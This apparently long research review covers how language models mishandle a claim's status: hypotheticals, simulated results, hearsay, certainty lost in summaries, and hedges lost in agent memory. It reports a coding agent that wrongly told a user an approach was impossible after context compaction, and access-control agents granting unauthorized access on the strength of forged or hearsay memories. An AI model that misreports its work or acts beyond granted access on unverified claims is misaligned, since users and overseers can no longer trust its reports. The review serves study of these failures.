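Attributing a user's invented premise to a source is harder to defend. Madiraju also gave models passages from an encyclopedia-based reading test and asked about facts that weren't in them. Some replies opened with "The passage states:" and then quoted the user's premise, for example that the Normans recorded 24 charters per year. This is a status upgrade, because it turns the user's supposition into a reported claim with a false source, and a reader who trusts the passage will trust the number. Madiraju doesn't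 give a rate for this error, so it could be rare.

### Unfinished events

A sentence can also leave open whether an event was completed. "The boy was running" implies that he ran, but "The carpenter was building a gazebo" doesn't imply that there is now a gazebo. Linguists call this contrast the imperfective paradox. Ma and Miyao (2026), in *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, asked seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether it followed that the carpenter built a gazebo. The options were true, false and unknown, and the correct answer was unknown.

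Six of the seven models answered "true" on at least 94% of the 100 items of this kind, and the seventh, Qwen2.5-7B, did so on 53%. Even when the sentence added that a storm had destroyed the frame before the roof was on, the models answered "true" between 46% and 75% of the time. The sentence describes an action in progress, so a reader can at most infer that it was completed. A model that makes the same mistake with a maintenance log could turn "was restoring the backup" into "restored the backup".

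The correct answers come from semantic theory rather than a survey of readers, and people might also picture a finished gazebo if the text doesn't mention a storm. Wrong answers are much harder to excuse when the text says a storm had already destroyed the gazebo.

Larger models did better. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 1.5-billion-parameter model treated every unfinished event as finished, while the 32-billion-parameter model correctly answered "unknown" 91% of the time. The 72-billion-parameter model was about as good at telling the two kinds of verb apart.

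Prompts were a less reliable fix, and neither of the following two made the model better at telling which cases called for caution. Ma and Miyao told models to first imagine three ways the event might be interrupted. Llama-3.1-8B then got 97% of the gazebo items right, but it stopped inferring that athletes who "were running" ran, and its score on those items fell from 98% to zero. Madiraju told a small Gemma model to label each question as one to answer, query or reject before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%.

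Ma and Miyao suggest that models encode the difference between "was building" and "built" but that an expectation of success overrides it when they answer. If so, this is another case of models representing a distinction without using it. However, Ma and Miyao measured the encoding in BERT, a much older model, not in any of the seven that made the mistakes. Their suggestion may be right, but checking it would require looking inside those seven models.

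### Hearsay and trusted sources

Turkish verbs show a speaker's stance towards a source through two past-tense endings. Grammars associate -DI with direct evidence or firm commitment, and -mIş with inference and hearsay. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, asked 75 native speakers to finish sentences that cited either a trusted source ("According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water ...") or a less trustworthy one, such as the lady next door. When speakers used one of the two endings, they chose -DI 68% of the time for trusted sources and 52% of the time for the others.

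The researchers then gave 200 such sentences to ten models, most of them small or adapted for Turkish, in three formats. Gemma-3-27B came closest to the human pattern. When told to use the past tense, it chose -DI in 98% of its usable answers for trusted sources and 85% for the rest. It shifted in the same direction as people but used -DI far more than they did. When Orbita could fill the gap freely, it shifted the opposite way, using -DI 67.5% of the time for trusted sources and 81.5% for untrusted ones. When the models had to pick one of two written-out verbs, most leaned slightly in the human direction, but no model's shift was statistically significant after correction for the number of models.

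The experiment used only hearsay and varied how trustworthy the source was, so it didn't test whether the models would reserve -DI for events the speaker saw. The results suggest that these models had learned the endings but not when Turkish speakers prefer each one.

In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) compared 19 English phrasings of a false belief, such as the belief that London is the capital of France. They tested 18 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters and included the 16 that knew enough of the facts. After each statement, they asked whether Paris was the capital and whether London was. A model counted as following the statement only if it answered no to the first question and yes to the second.

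Appeals to authority and commands like "Remember that London is the capital of France" persuaded the models more than average. Weak claims with "might" and reports of someone's belief ("My brother believes ...") persuaded them less than average. Hearsay, as in "I've heard that ...", was in neither group. So the models responded to how the speaker presented a claim, and partly in a sensible way.

Models followed suppositions more than average and counterfactuals less. But if someone writes "Suppose London is the capital of France" and immediately asks whether London is the capital of France, "yes" is a reasonable answer within the supposition. The test can't distinguish a model that is answering within the supposition from one that has mistaken it for fact. To do that, the researchers would have had to end the supposition and then ask about the real France.

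Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested whether recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, distinguish information from hearsay. Each model estimated the probability of a statement about a scene, then estimated it again after receiving another piece of information. For example, if the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby should lower that probability. The added information was introduced with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

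Most models gave hearsay somewhat less weight. New information moved the estimates in the right direction by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model and set-up. In 13 of 15 set-ups, the movement was 2 to 9 points smaller with "Someone said that". The exceptions, gpt-oss-120b and a small Qwen model, showed no clear difference.

Healthy scepticism explains only part of this. In the set-ups where Jhang examined it, the hearsay wording also made estimates more likely to move in the wrong direction. A model that simply trusted "someone" less would still move its estimate in the right direction, only less far. There is also no human benchmark for how large the discount should be, so nobody can tell from these numbers whether 2 points is too little or 9 too much.

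### Recognising a reliable source and relying on it

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) contains the clearest measurements of the gap between recognising a distinction and using it. In its invented scenarios, two observers disagree about a fact, such as where something is. Seven of one observer's eight earlier reports were correct, compared with four of the other's eight. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model which observer had the better record and which observer's account it supported. Then they swapped the records and changed nothing else.

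After the swap, a model that always sided with the better record would reverse its choice, a shift of 100 percentage points, while a model that ignored the records wouldn't shift at all. The last column of the table comes from a related test that measured the effect of giving reports separate original evidence instead of one shared record.

| Model | Identified the better record | Shift after swapping records | Shift from separate evidence |
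|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 70 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points | 55 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 18 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 27 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 0.7 points |

All six models almost always knew which observer was more reliable, but the effect of this knowledge on their choices ranged from none to total. Zhang and colleagues don't count either version of events as correct, since the better observer could be wrong this time. But when everything else is equal, there seems to be little reason to ignore the difference between a good record and one no better than chance. Models that ignore this difference can't just be failing to notice it. For another model, Qwen3.5-27B, the researchers looked only at scenarios in which it had correctly identified the better record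 both before and after the swap, and the shift was still under 1 point.

The last column matters for stories that spread by repetition. Dozens of outlets repeating one colonel's talk provide only one piece of evidence. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were sensitive to the difference between repeated and independent reports. GPT-6 Sol barely reacted to it in the test shown, but shifted by 42 points in another test, where two messengers carried either the same record or separate ones. How a model uses a source evidently depends on the situation, so a single score for "source awareness" would be misleading.

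Better instructions close some of the gap. When the researchers restated the relevant facts at the end of the prompt, Qwen3.5-27B's shift after a swap rose from 1 to 26 points. Arranging the same facts as an orderly record made no further difference, but adding a rule for how to weigh them raised the shift to 64 points. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B ignored the observers' records throughout. For models like Qwen3.5-27B, marking where a claim came from may have little effect unless the model is also told how to use that information.

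### What this leaves untested

At least in open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, hidden states represent whether an event is probable, improbable or impossible. Researchers can't check this in the same way in a closed commercial model unless the company gives them access to its hidden states. None of these studies looked for an internal representation of the distinctions between actual, simulated and supposed events, which matter most to a reader of the drone story.

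The most recent evidence on how models use these distinctions is about sources. Current models can identify the more reliable of two sources almost perfectly, and most give hearsay slightly less weight, but they differ enormously in how much a source's record affects their conclusions. The evidence on suppositions and unfinished events comes from GPT-4 and its contemporaries or from open models with at most 72 billion parameters. Larger models did much better on unfinished events, so the strongest current models would probably do well on single sentences of this kind. These tests don't measure whether models can keep track of a supposition over a long conversation or notice when it ends.

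None of these experiments tested simulated claims, for example by giving a model a simulator's log and a field report of the same event and asking which one described something that happened.

Misreading therefore explains some failures, especially in older and smaller models, but it can't be the default explanation for all of them. A recent model that drops "in simulation" from a summary may still have interpreted the phrase correctly.

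## What happens to a claim's status in summaries and rewrites

A model that reads a claim correctly can still change its status when rewriting it. Nobody appears to have measured how often models report thought experiments as real events. Models also often make claims sound more certain when rewriting them, and researchers have measured this failure much better. Certainty and status can change independently, so this is indirect evidence about status. But the experiments show how easily models drop or replace the small words that a claim's status may depend on.

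### Certainty distortion

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, define certainty distortion as a change in how certain a text sounds after a rewrite that should have preserved its meaning. If c(x) is the certainty that a text x expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change in one rewrite is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

A positive δ means that the rewrite sounds more certain than the source. A model's certainty distortion (CD) is the share of its rewrites in which δ isn't zero:

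CD = (rewrites with δ ≠ 0) ÷ (all rewrites)

For example, if a model rewrites ten sentences, making three sound more certain and one less certain, its distortion is 40%. The formula counts a slight change the same as a large one.

The researchers used 397 one-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of which they chose for their uncertain wording. Five models paraphrased every sentence. The models also rewrote the scientific findings as a *New York Times* journalist might, and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients. The table shows how often each model changed a sentence's certainty.

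| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-rays, paraphrased | X-rays, simplified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 37.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 49.4% |

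Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. But on X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama lowered it more often than it raised it. On scientific findings, these two models raised and lowered certainty about equally often.

A very tentative sentence has more room to become certain than to become more tentative, so some of the increases in certainty could come from the limits of the scale. To check, Belem and colleagues compared the most and least certain quarters of the scientific findings. All the models except GPT-5.4 nano made 50% to 75% of the tentative sentences more certain, but the models made only 20% to 50% of the confident ones less certain. If the limits of the scale were the only cause, the two ranges should have been about the same.

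### How reliable the measurements are

No instrument measures c, so the researchers had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare each source with its rewrite. This judge saw them as Text A and Text B, without knowing which was the original, and chose one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It then judged each pair again with the order reversed. If the two answers picked different texts, the pair counted as a tie.

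The researchers then asked 129 people to make the same kind of comparison on 240 of the pairs. They agreed with one another only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The judge's answers correlated at 0.47 with the average human answer, while a typical person's correlated at 0.34 with the average of everyone else's, so the judge is a better guide to general opinion than a typical person. But when people disagree this much, many pairs may have no right answer. Comparisons between models are more trustworthy than the judge's answer on any one sentence because they average over hundreds of pairs.

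The judge also finds some differences that probably aren't there. In a preliminary test, the researchers gave an earlier version 100 pairs they had designed to be equally certain. It labelled nine of the rewrites more certain and four less certain. If the final version makes similar mistakes, they account for a noticeable part of the distortion in the table, and perhaps for some of the tilt towards certainty, but they can't account for rates of 75%.

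Most of the changes were also slight. When the researchers counted only the pairs for which the judge chose "clearly", distortion in the news rewrites fell from 44–75% to 4–16%. Four of the five models still made more claims clearly stronger than clearly weaker. The judge found a change of certainty, slight or clear, in 23.9% of the news versions that journalists had written of the same findings. Every model exceeded that rate, though the comparison is rough because the journalists may have known more about each study than one sentence.

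### Larger models and repeated rewriting

The models in the table are mostly small or fast ones, so Belem and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with larger models from the same families. On news rewriting, the distortion rate was 69.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, compared with 74.8% for Haiku. GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of 46.1% of the findings, slightly more than its nano version. It raised certainty in only 15.1%, so it must have lowered it in 31%, about twice as many. Using a larger model evidently doesn't solve the problem, and not every model tends to raise certainty. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

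Text often goes through several rewrites, for example when one person summarises a report and a colleague turns the summary into slides. One experiment imitated this by having each model paraphrase its own output five times. With scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first round. With X-ray sentences, the change continued to build up over later rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of these sentences after one round and 40% after five. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" became "may be present" and then "are present". Sentences that had become more certain than the original rarely went back, which makes sense because each round started from the previous output, where the original hedge was already missing.

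X-ray reports contain about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per hundred words as the scientific findings, so summaries of them can lose more. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) examined uncertain diagnoses in clinical text, using GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. When these models summarised a patient's case for another clinician, they preserved only 43% to 46% of the uncertainty. They turned most of the remaining uncertain diagnoses into definite ones, rather than making a smaller change such as "probable" to "very likely".

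These losses look far worse than the ones in the table, partly because half the X-ray sentences there were already confident. The choice of what to count matters even more in longer texts. When Belem and colleagues had models rewrite the whole findings section of X-ray reports, only 2% to 5% of sentences changed in certainty, but most sentences in such reports are plain descriptions with no hedge to lose. In whole scientific abstracts, 15% to 25% of claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. The researchers call these results initial evidence because they haven't checked this version of the judge against human judgments.

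### Why rewrites sound more certain

Compression is the most obvious reason a rewritten claim sounds more certain than its source. A summary has to leave something out, and a model can cut "the evidence suggests that" without making the sentence ungrammatical or changing its topic. Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain. But length isn't the whole explanation, because several models also raised the certainty in about half of the news rewrites that were within one word of the source's length.

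News style itself seems to add certainty. In one scientific source, a proposed mechanism "is also consistent with" certain genetic experiments. In Claude Haiku's news version, this became a "discovery confirmed by genetic studies". Consistency is weak support, since rival mechanisms may fit the same results. The models also often opened with "Researchers have discovered", which makes a tentative interpretation sound like an event. GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the scientists' verbs and had the lowest distortion of the five models.

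Neither cause explains why models changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the findings when they were simply paraphrasing, not imitating a journalist. The researchers checked whether models strengthen claims they believe and weaken claims they doubt, but found no meaningful correlation. Another possibility is that training on human preferences rewards decisive answers. Earlier studies found this tendency in question answering, but it hasn't been tested as an explanation for why rewriting changes certainty.

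### From certainty to status

If a model rewrites "In the simulator, the drone hit the tower" as "The drone hit the tower", it turns a simulated claim into one about the actual world. Both sentences sound completely certain, so even a perfect check for changes in certainty would miss the distortion.

Rewrites can also keep the detail that shows a claim's status. One of the scientific findings was favourable to a cancer drug delivery system that the researchers had tried on tumours grown in chicken eggs, which stand in for patients as a simulator stands in for a battlefield. Llama's news version called this a "breakthrough in ovarian cancer treatment", but it and the other four versions all mentioned the eggs. The eggs were hard to leave out because the original sentence recommends the egg method.

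A few of the published rewrites change a claim's status. One source's conclusion was that a programme of vitamin D and exercise "would have positive effects" on abdominal fat. Claude Haiku wrote that the programme "significantly reduced" it, which turns a conclusion into a measured result. Another source began "If a birth is a positive life event" and then gave the time when the resulting happiness "may be" strongest. Gemini changed the opening to "Considering birth as a positive life event" and "may be" to "is". The new opening turns a supposition into a premise that the reader is meant to accept. This is similar to presenting a thought experiment as fact, although the rewrite doesn't present an imaginary event as real.

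In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) sorted the reasons people disagree about whether a summary is faithful into 16 types. One type, decontextualization, covers summaries that remove crucial context, including by "presenting hypothetical scenarios as facts". In their invented example, a security expert tells a conference that if a country attacked the power grid, millions could lose electricity for weeks. The expert stresses that this is a worst case and not a prediction. In the summary, an expert has "warned that millions could be left without power" because of cyberattacks. The summary keeps the hedge "could" but omits the hypothetical scenario it applied to.

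Linguists looked for these problems in 770 sentences from meeting summaries and found 14 cases of decontextualization, or just under 2%. These include other kinds of missing context, and there is no count of the hypotheticals in the meetings, so the figure isn't a rate for lost hypotheticals. The linguists were also looking for ambiguity, so they may have left out sentences that were wrong but clear. Koupaee and colleagues treat decontextualization as making a summary hard to evaluate. That's reasonable for the power grid example, where "warned" fits both a scenario and a real threat, but a summary that read "A cyberattack left millions without power" would be false rather than ambiguous.

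In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) deliberately created errors to train and test fact-checking models. One of their nine methods rewrites speculation as fact, so that "The company forecast growth" becomes "The company grew". This upgrades the claim's status from an inference about the future to an apparent observation of the past. The researchers class such upgrades as predicate errors, along with errors that state the wrong relation between things. GPT-4.1 correctly identified 86% of predicate errors and GPT-5 only 64%, while two small models trained on the researchers' examples identified about 94%. This suggests that models can learn to catch predicate errors, but the results don't show how often summarisers make them or how well a checker would do on status upgrades alone.

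A forecast differs from a thought experiment in that the forecaster expects it to come true. A checker trained to look for "forecast" and "might" could easily miss a thought experiment that began with "imagine" two pages earlier.

Summaries of research also often turn observations into general claims. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. It looked for three changes: from a statement about particular people to one about a whole category, from past tense to present, and from a description to a recommendation. In one example, caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" extra heartbeats in a trial, and ChatGPT's summary said that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The change of tense turns the trial's observation into a general rule,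 which is an inference, and the summary doesn't mark it as one.

In their summaries, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B turned observations into general rules in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. Claude's summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals in this respect. For 100 medical articles that human experts had also summarised, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times higher in the models' summaries. Many of the overgeneralised sentences still contained "suggests" or "may", so keeping these hedges didn't preserve the claim's status. All ten models tested date from early 2025 or before. The percentages also don't show how often models turn a thought experiment into an event, which is nearly the reverse change.

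There is therefore very little direct evidence on whether models report thought experiments as real events. It consists of a couple of published rewrites that come close to doing so, a category in an error list with an invented example, and a set of errors that researchers made on purpose. None of these studies gave models a collection of thought experiments and counted how many they reported as events, although such a test would be easy to run. Models probably make this mistake sometimes, because they so often drop "may" and "suggests". But "scenario" could be harder to drop than "may" when the whole document is about the scenario.

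### Prompts and temperature

Prompt instructions reduce distortion but don't eliminate it. Belem and colleagues told models summarising scientific findings to preserve the meaning, avoid hallucinating, and preserve the degree of certainty. These instructions cut the average distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news rewrites. The instruction about certainty also removed most of the imbalance between raising and lowering certainty, so that the models did each about equally often. An organisation that looked only at the average change would think it had solved the problem, even though about 40% of its texts were still too certain or not certain enough. In the clinical summaries of *Possible or Definite?*, a more careful prompt increased the share of uncertainty preserved to between 56% and 63%.

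A general request for accuracy can backfire. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled. They suggest, but haven't tested, that this resembles people thinking of a pink elephant because they were told not to. General instructions didn't backfire in Belem and colleagues' study, so it's probably safest to name what the model should preserve. None of these studies tested the instruction "say which parts are hypothetical".

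Findings also conflict on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. At zero, the model always or nearly always picks the most likely word. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at zero than at 0.7, and they recommend low settings. Belem and colleagues found 9% to 20% more certainty distortion at zero than at their usual setting of 1. The two teams measured different things with different models, so they could both be right. A low temperature might preserve a claim's scope while making its wording more certain.

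### Losing a frame stated only once

A hedge is usually in the same clause as the claim it qualifies, but a frame such as "suppose" or "imagine" can be pages away. A writer typically sets up a scenario once, then describes its events in plain sentences because constant reminders would be tiresome. Someone who summarises the document looks for the important events and can easily leave out the sentence that sets up the scenario, since it may not describe any.

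Losing the frame differs from the failures that Belem and colleagues measured in single sentences, where the model was given the whole source and changed the wording. A frame can be lost without any change of wording, so an instruction to preserve certainty might not prevent it. Software that splits a long document into parts and summarises each one separately makes the problem worse. If only the first part contains the word "suppose", the model summarising the fifth part has only the content to indicate that the events are invented.

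Fact-checking may not catch the loss of a claim's status either. A common method, which Bai and colleagues also use, is to find the sentences in the source that support each sentence of the summary. If both the summary and the scenario contain "The pump failed", the sentences match exactly. The checker would detect the problem only if it also retrieved the opening line, which marks the scenario as hypothetical.

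### One memo, two summaries

The following invented memo contains a hypothetical claim, a simulated one and a record of something that happened:

> In the scenario for the March workshop, an intruder takes over the AI system that doses chlorine at the Eastfield water plant. At 02:00 the system stops dosing. The night operator sees normal readings because the intruder has also altered the display. By 07:00, untreated water has reached 30,000 homes. When engineers switched off dosing in the plant's simulator, chlorine fell below the legal minimum after four hours. In 2019 a pump fault stopped dosing at the plant itself, and staff noticed within 20 minutes.

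A bad summary might be:

> An intruder took over the chlorine system at the Eastfield water plant, and untreated water reached 30,000 homes. Chlorine fell below the legal minimum after four hours. Staff noticed an earlier failure within 20 minutes.

Every statement here has a close match in the memo, but the summary describes a public health emergency that never happened. The first sentence omits that the attack was hypothetical. The second omits that its result came from a simulator, so it looks like a measurement taken during the attack and makes the attack more believable. The third is about a real failure, but it misleads because "earlier" implies that there has been another one since. An AI agent that saved this summary in its notes could later treat it as an incident report.

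Adding "may have" wouldn't help here, just as it wouldn't help in the viral drone tweet. A single "hypothetically" at the top would make the 2019 failure sound imaginary too.

A better summary is:

> In a workshop scenario, an intruder takes over the chlorine system at the Eastfield water plant, and untreated water reaches 30,000 homes. In the plant's simulator, chlorine fell below the legal minimum four hours after dosing stopped. In a real failure in 2019, staff noticed within 20 minutes.

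This takes 13 more words. The scenario is in the present tense, which makes it harder to mistake for news. The simulator result stays in the past tense because engineers did run the simulator and saw the chlorine level fall in it. Calling a pump fault "real" would be odd in most documents, but here it distinguishes the 2019 failure from the two that didn't happen.

The better summary also makes clear which claims the simulator run supports. The run is evidence only of how fast chlorine would fall, but the bad summary makes it look like evidence that an intruder could get in and that 30,000 homes would receive the water. However, the better summary leaves out the altered display, which explains why nobody in the scenario notices for hours when staff in 2019 noticed within 20 minutes. A reader planning the plant's defences would want that detail.

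Each sentence of the better summary has its own marker, so someone can copy any sentence into an email without losing the claim's status. If the summary had opened with "This memo describes a scenario" and left the remaining sentences unmarked, it would have been accurate, but the next person to shorten it could have repeated the mistake.

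## What happens to a claim's status in an agent's memory

When an AI agent saves a summary that leaves out whether a claim was hypothetical, simulated or observed, it may act on that summary weeks later without seeing the original. A language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so developers give agents a memory, usually a store of short notes. The software searches these notes and adds what it finds to the model's prompt.

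### From conversation to stored fact

*Thinking Ahead* (2026) describes a simple memory system. The system logs every conversation, and every few sessions a model extracts short statements about the user's plans, preferences and past. The system adds new facts and updates old ones. Once 50 new facts have built up, it merges those that are similar and close in date. When the user next asks for something, the system searches the facts but not the logs, so the model that answers receives only the wording of the stored fact.

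Suppose a manager tells such an agent, "I heard the Leeds office might close." The qualifiers "I heard" and "might" can disappear at several points:

- The model that extracts facts may write "The Leeds office is closing", because its task is to produce short statements that make sense on their own.
- If the manager only asks whether the office is closing, the model may store the question's premise. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, has a rule against this: "is my shoe broken?" must never yield "the shoe is broken".
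- A later merge may combine the hedged note with a flat one.

The search won't filter out a doubtful note either, since a rumour about the office is as relevant to a question about it as an announcement is. Even if a qualifier reaches the model that answers, the model may ignore it.

The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) concludes that the dominant ways of condensing memories remove the distinctions between the memories' sources by design. An agent then can't say where a fact came from when someone challenges it, which is when the source matters most.

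Long sessions have a similar problem. When a conversation outgrows what the model can process, the software replaces the older part with something shorter, which is called compaction. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes a coding agent that had settled on a way to do exactly what the user wanted. After compaction, it built a workaround instead and wrongly told the user that the first approach was impossible. When the researchers reran the session 15 times without compaction, the agent kept to its plan every time. This is only one case, but the agent reversed its conclusion without any new evidence.

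### Confident wording and what agents do with it

Alex Kwon, an independent researcher, wrote three papers in 2026 about how memory affects a claim's status. The first, *Manufactured Confidence* (June), measures what agents do with claims in different wordings. Kwon set up an agent that controls access to a company's files. Alice, a fictional employee, has viewer clearance, the lowest level, but the agent's memory contains a claim that she is an admin. The agent can grant a request, deny it or escalate it to someone else. The table shows how often it granted access that Alice shouldn't have had.

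| Claim in memory | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Credited to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Credited to the "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| "Never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

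The 81% recurs because of Kwon's mix of requests, in which the agents granted whatever an admin could open and refused only what required an owner. Kwon concludes that agents respond to how confident a claim sounds, not to its source. The second row is the best evidence for this, because a user's word shouldn't be enough to open restricted files, yet only Haiku gave it clearly less weight. The third row is weaker evidence because a real system of record would deserve trust, and the agent had no way to tell that this one was forged.

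One hedge, "Alice is reportedly an admin", had the same effect as the flat statement on four of the five models. Kwon read the reasons that three of the models gave for granting these requests. GPT-4o mini and Llama never treated "reportedly" as a sign of doubt. Sonnet wrote in 18 of 19 cases that the clearance was unconfirmed, but granted access anyway. Most of these models are old or small by current standards. The newer GPT-5.4 wrongly granted 5% of requests when the claim was worded as hearsay, compared with 54% for GPT-4o mini.

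Kwon also tested whether mem0 and LangMem, two memory products that extract facts from conversations, create such flat claims. The five sentences in the main test contain no hedges, so the test doesn't show the tools turning hedged remarks into confident facts, as Kwon describes. One sentence was "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday." Storing this as a plain fact loses who said it, but doesn't remove any expression of doubt. A smaller test of another product, Zep, is better evidence. For 11 of 12 fictional people, Zep turned "rumor has it" into a flat statement that the person had been promoted, but it never did this with "probably".

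In the access test, only GPT-4o mini and Qwen ignored a passive "unverified" tag on a memory, although the paper's summary says that agents ignore it. Both models wrongly granted 77% of requests with or without the tag. The tag reduced the rate of wrongful grants to 71% for Llama, 33% for Haiku and 18% for Sonnet. An explicit instruction not to trust the memory stopped wrongful grants on every model, but the agents then escalated every request, even when the memory was correct.

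According to Kwon, models ignore a label placed beside a confident sentence but respond when the doubt is part of the claim itself. This explanation doesn't fit all the results. "Alice is an admin, though this is unverified" also puts a label beside a confident sentence, yet similar wordings cut wrongful grants to between 0% and 27%. The exact wording evidently matters a lot, and nobody has worked out why.

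Changing the instructions for extracting facts was more promising. When Kwon told the extracting model to keep hedges and attributions, wrongful grants based on hedged hearsay fell from 45% to 10%. The agent still acted on statements that had been confident from the start.

### Detecting lost qualifiers

In August, *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) released a program that compares each new memory with its source and flags missing qualifiers. It relies mostly on word lists, which can be nearly complete for negation because English has few explicit ways of saying "not". But people express doubt and credit sources in too many ways for a list to cover them all.

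Tests on text that other researchers had annotated confirmed this. The lists found 94% of negations, 66% of hedges and 49% of attributions, and about one flag in ten was wrong. Adding forty terms raised detection on a set of deliberately unusual phrasings from 25% to 92%, but the program caught only 14% of a second set, which Kwon wrote afterwards. A language model asked whether a sentence contained a hedge or an attribution found 15 to 17 percentage points more of them than the lists did.

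The program also checks for dropped conditions, the closest topic to hypothetical claims in the three papers. It found 67% of conditionals, but 39% of its flags were wrong, partly because "if" can also mean "whether".

Kwon also tried showing a model the source and the memory and asking whether the memory would mislead a later reader. On 44 real memories, 20 of them bad, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 30% of the bad ones and Claude Sonnet 5 caught 50%. The word lists caught 95%, although Kwon had tuned the program on the same data. The models often let a memory pass because it preserved the "core fact", even though it had lost the reason to doubt that fact.

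In the paper, 11 of the 20 bad memories from conversational hearsay (55%) had lost a qualifier, compared with 2 of the 29 from business email (7%). Kwon's next paper wrongly describes these percentages as shares of all memories. The conversations were written to contain hearsay, so 55% is an upper bound for that setting. Kwon was the only person who labelled the emails, and on a second pass gave the same label only 70% of the time.

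Most of the bad email memories were simply wrong. A model produced the memory "Lynn works with Steve in logistics" from an email asking Lynn and Steve whether the logistics department could build a report. The model invented a fact from a question, much as in the shoe example, rather than dropping a hedge.

In a trial on an unmodified version of mem0, the program flagged 5 of the 8 memories that came from hedged hearsay. One source was "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg". mem0 recorded as fact that Alice had been promoted "around late July or early August 2026", a date that was not in the source.

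Zhan, Guo and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2026) ran a larger test of the same problem in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. They paired each of seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most adapted from real products, with each of seven models. Each conversation contained a claim that came only from a tool, a third party or the assistant, and that the user never confirmed. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model stored at least some of these claims as if they had better backing than they did. In the remaining combination, it stored none of them.

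On average, the models left out 74% of the claims, stored 18% without the limits of their source and stored 8% with those limits intact. The claims they stored therefore lost those limits about two-thirds of the time. Instructions helped here too. When the researchers marked which claims the model had to store, it upgraded 56% of them. This fell to 10% when they also told the model to preserve who said what and whether it was uncertain or hypothetical. However, none of the seven types of claim was a thought experiment.

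### Fields and brackets

Kwon's third paper, also from August, asks how to write a note so that its status survives when a model later shortens it. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, proposes a write schema, a fixed form for each new memory:

| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIM | The statement itself | The ventilator supplier is closing its warehouse |
| SOURCE | Who or what it came from | A nurse, quoting a delivery driver |
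| CERTAINTY | Asserted, hedged, rumor or unverified | Rumor |
| AS_OF | When it held | 3 March |

The experiment used 60 claims on subjects from medicine to scheduling. Kwon wrote each claim as a note in two formats, one with labelled fields for source and certainty and one with the same information in brackets after the claim. A model then had to compress the note, along with unrelated ones, into at most 25 or 12 words. In a separate call, the model received only the result and classified it as presenting the claim as established, presenting it as qualified, or omitting it.

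Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the status of 30.3% of the notes with fields and 14.4% of those with brackets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept the status of 56.1% with fields and 40.8% with brackets. Fields did better than brackets for 37 claims and worse for 2 on Haiku, and better for 30 and worse for 8 on Sonnet. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims and published a prediction before testing the models on them. The difference between fields and brackets on Haiku was again about 16 percentage points.

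Even with fields, Haiku lost the status more than two-thirds of the time, often because it dropped the claim. Dropping a claim is less dangerous than keeping it without its status. With a 25-word limit, Haiku stored 28% of the bracketed claims as bare facts, but only 11% of those with fields.

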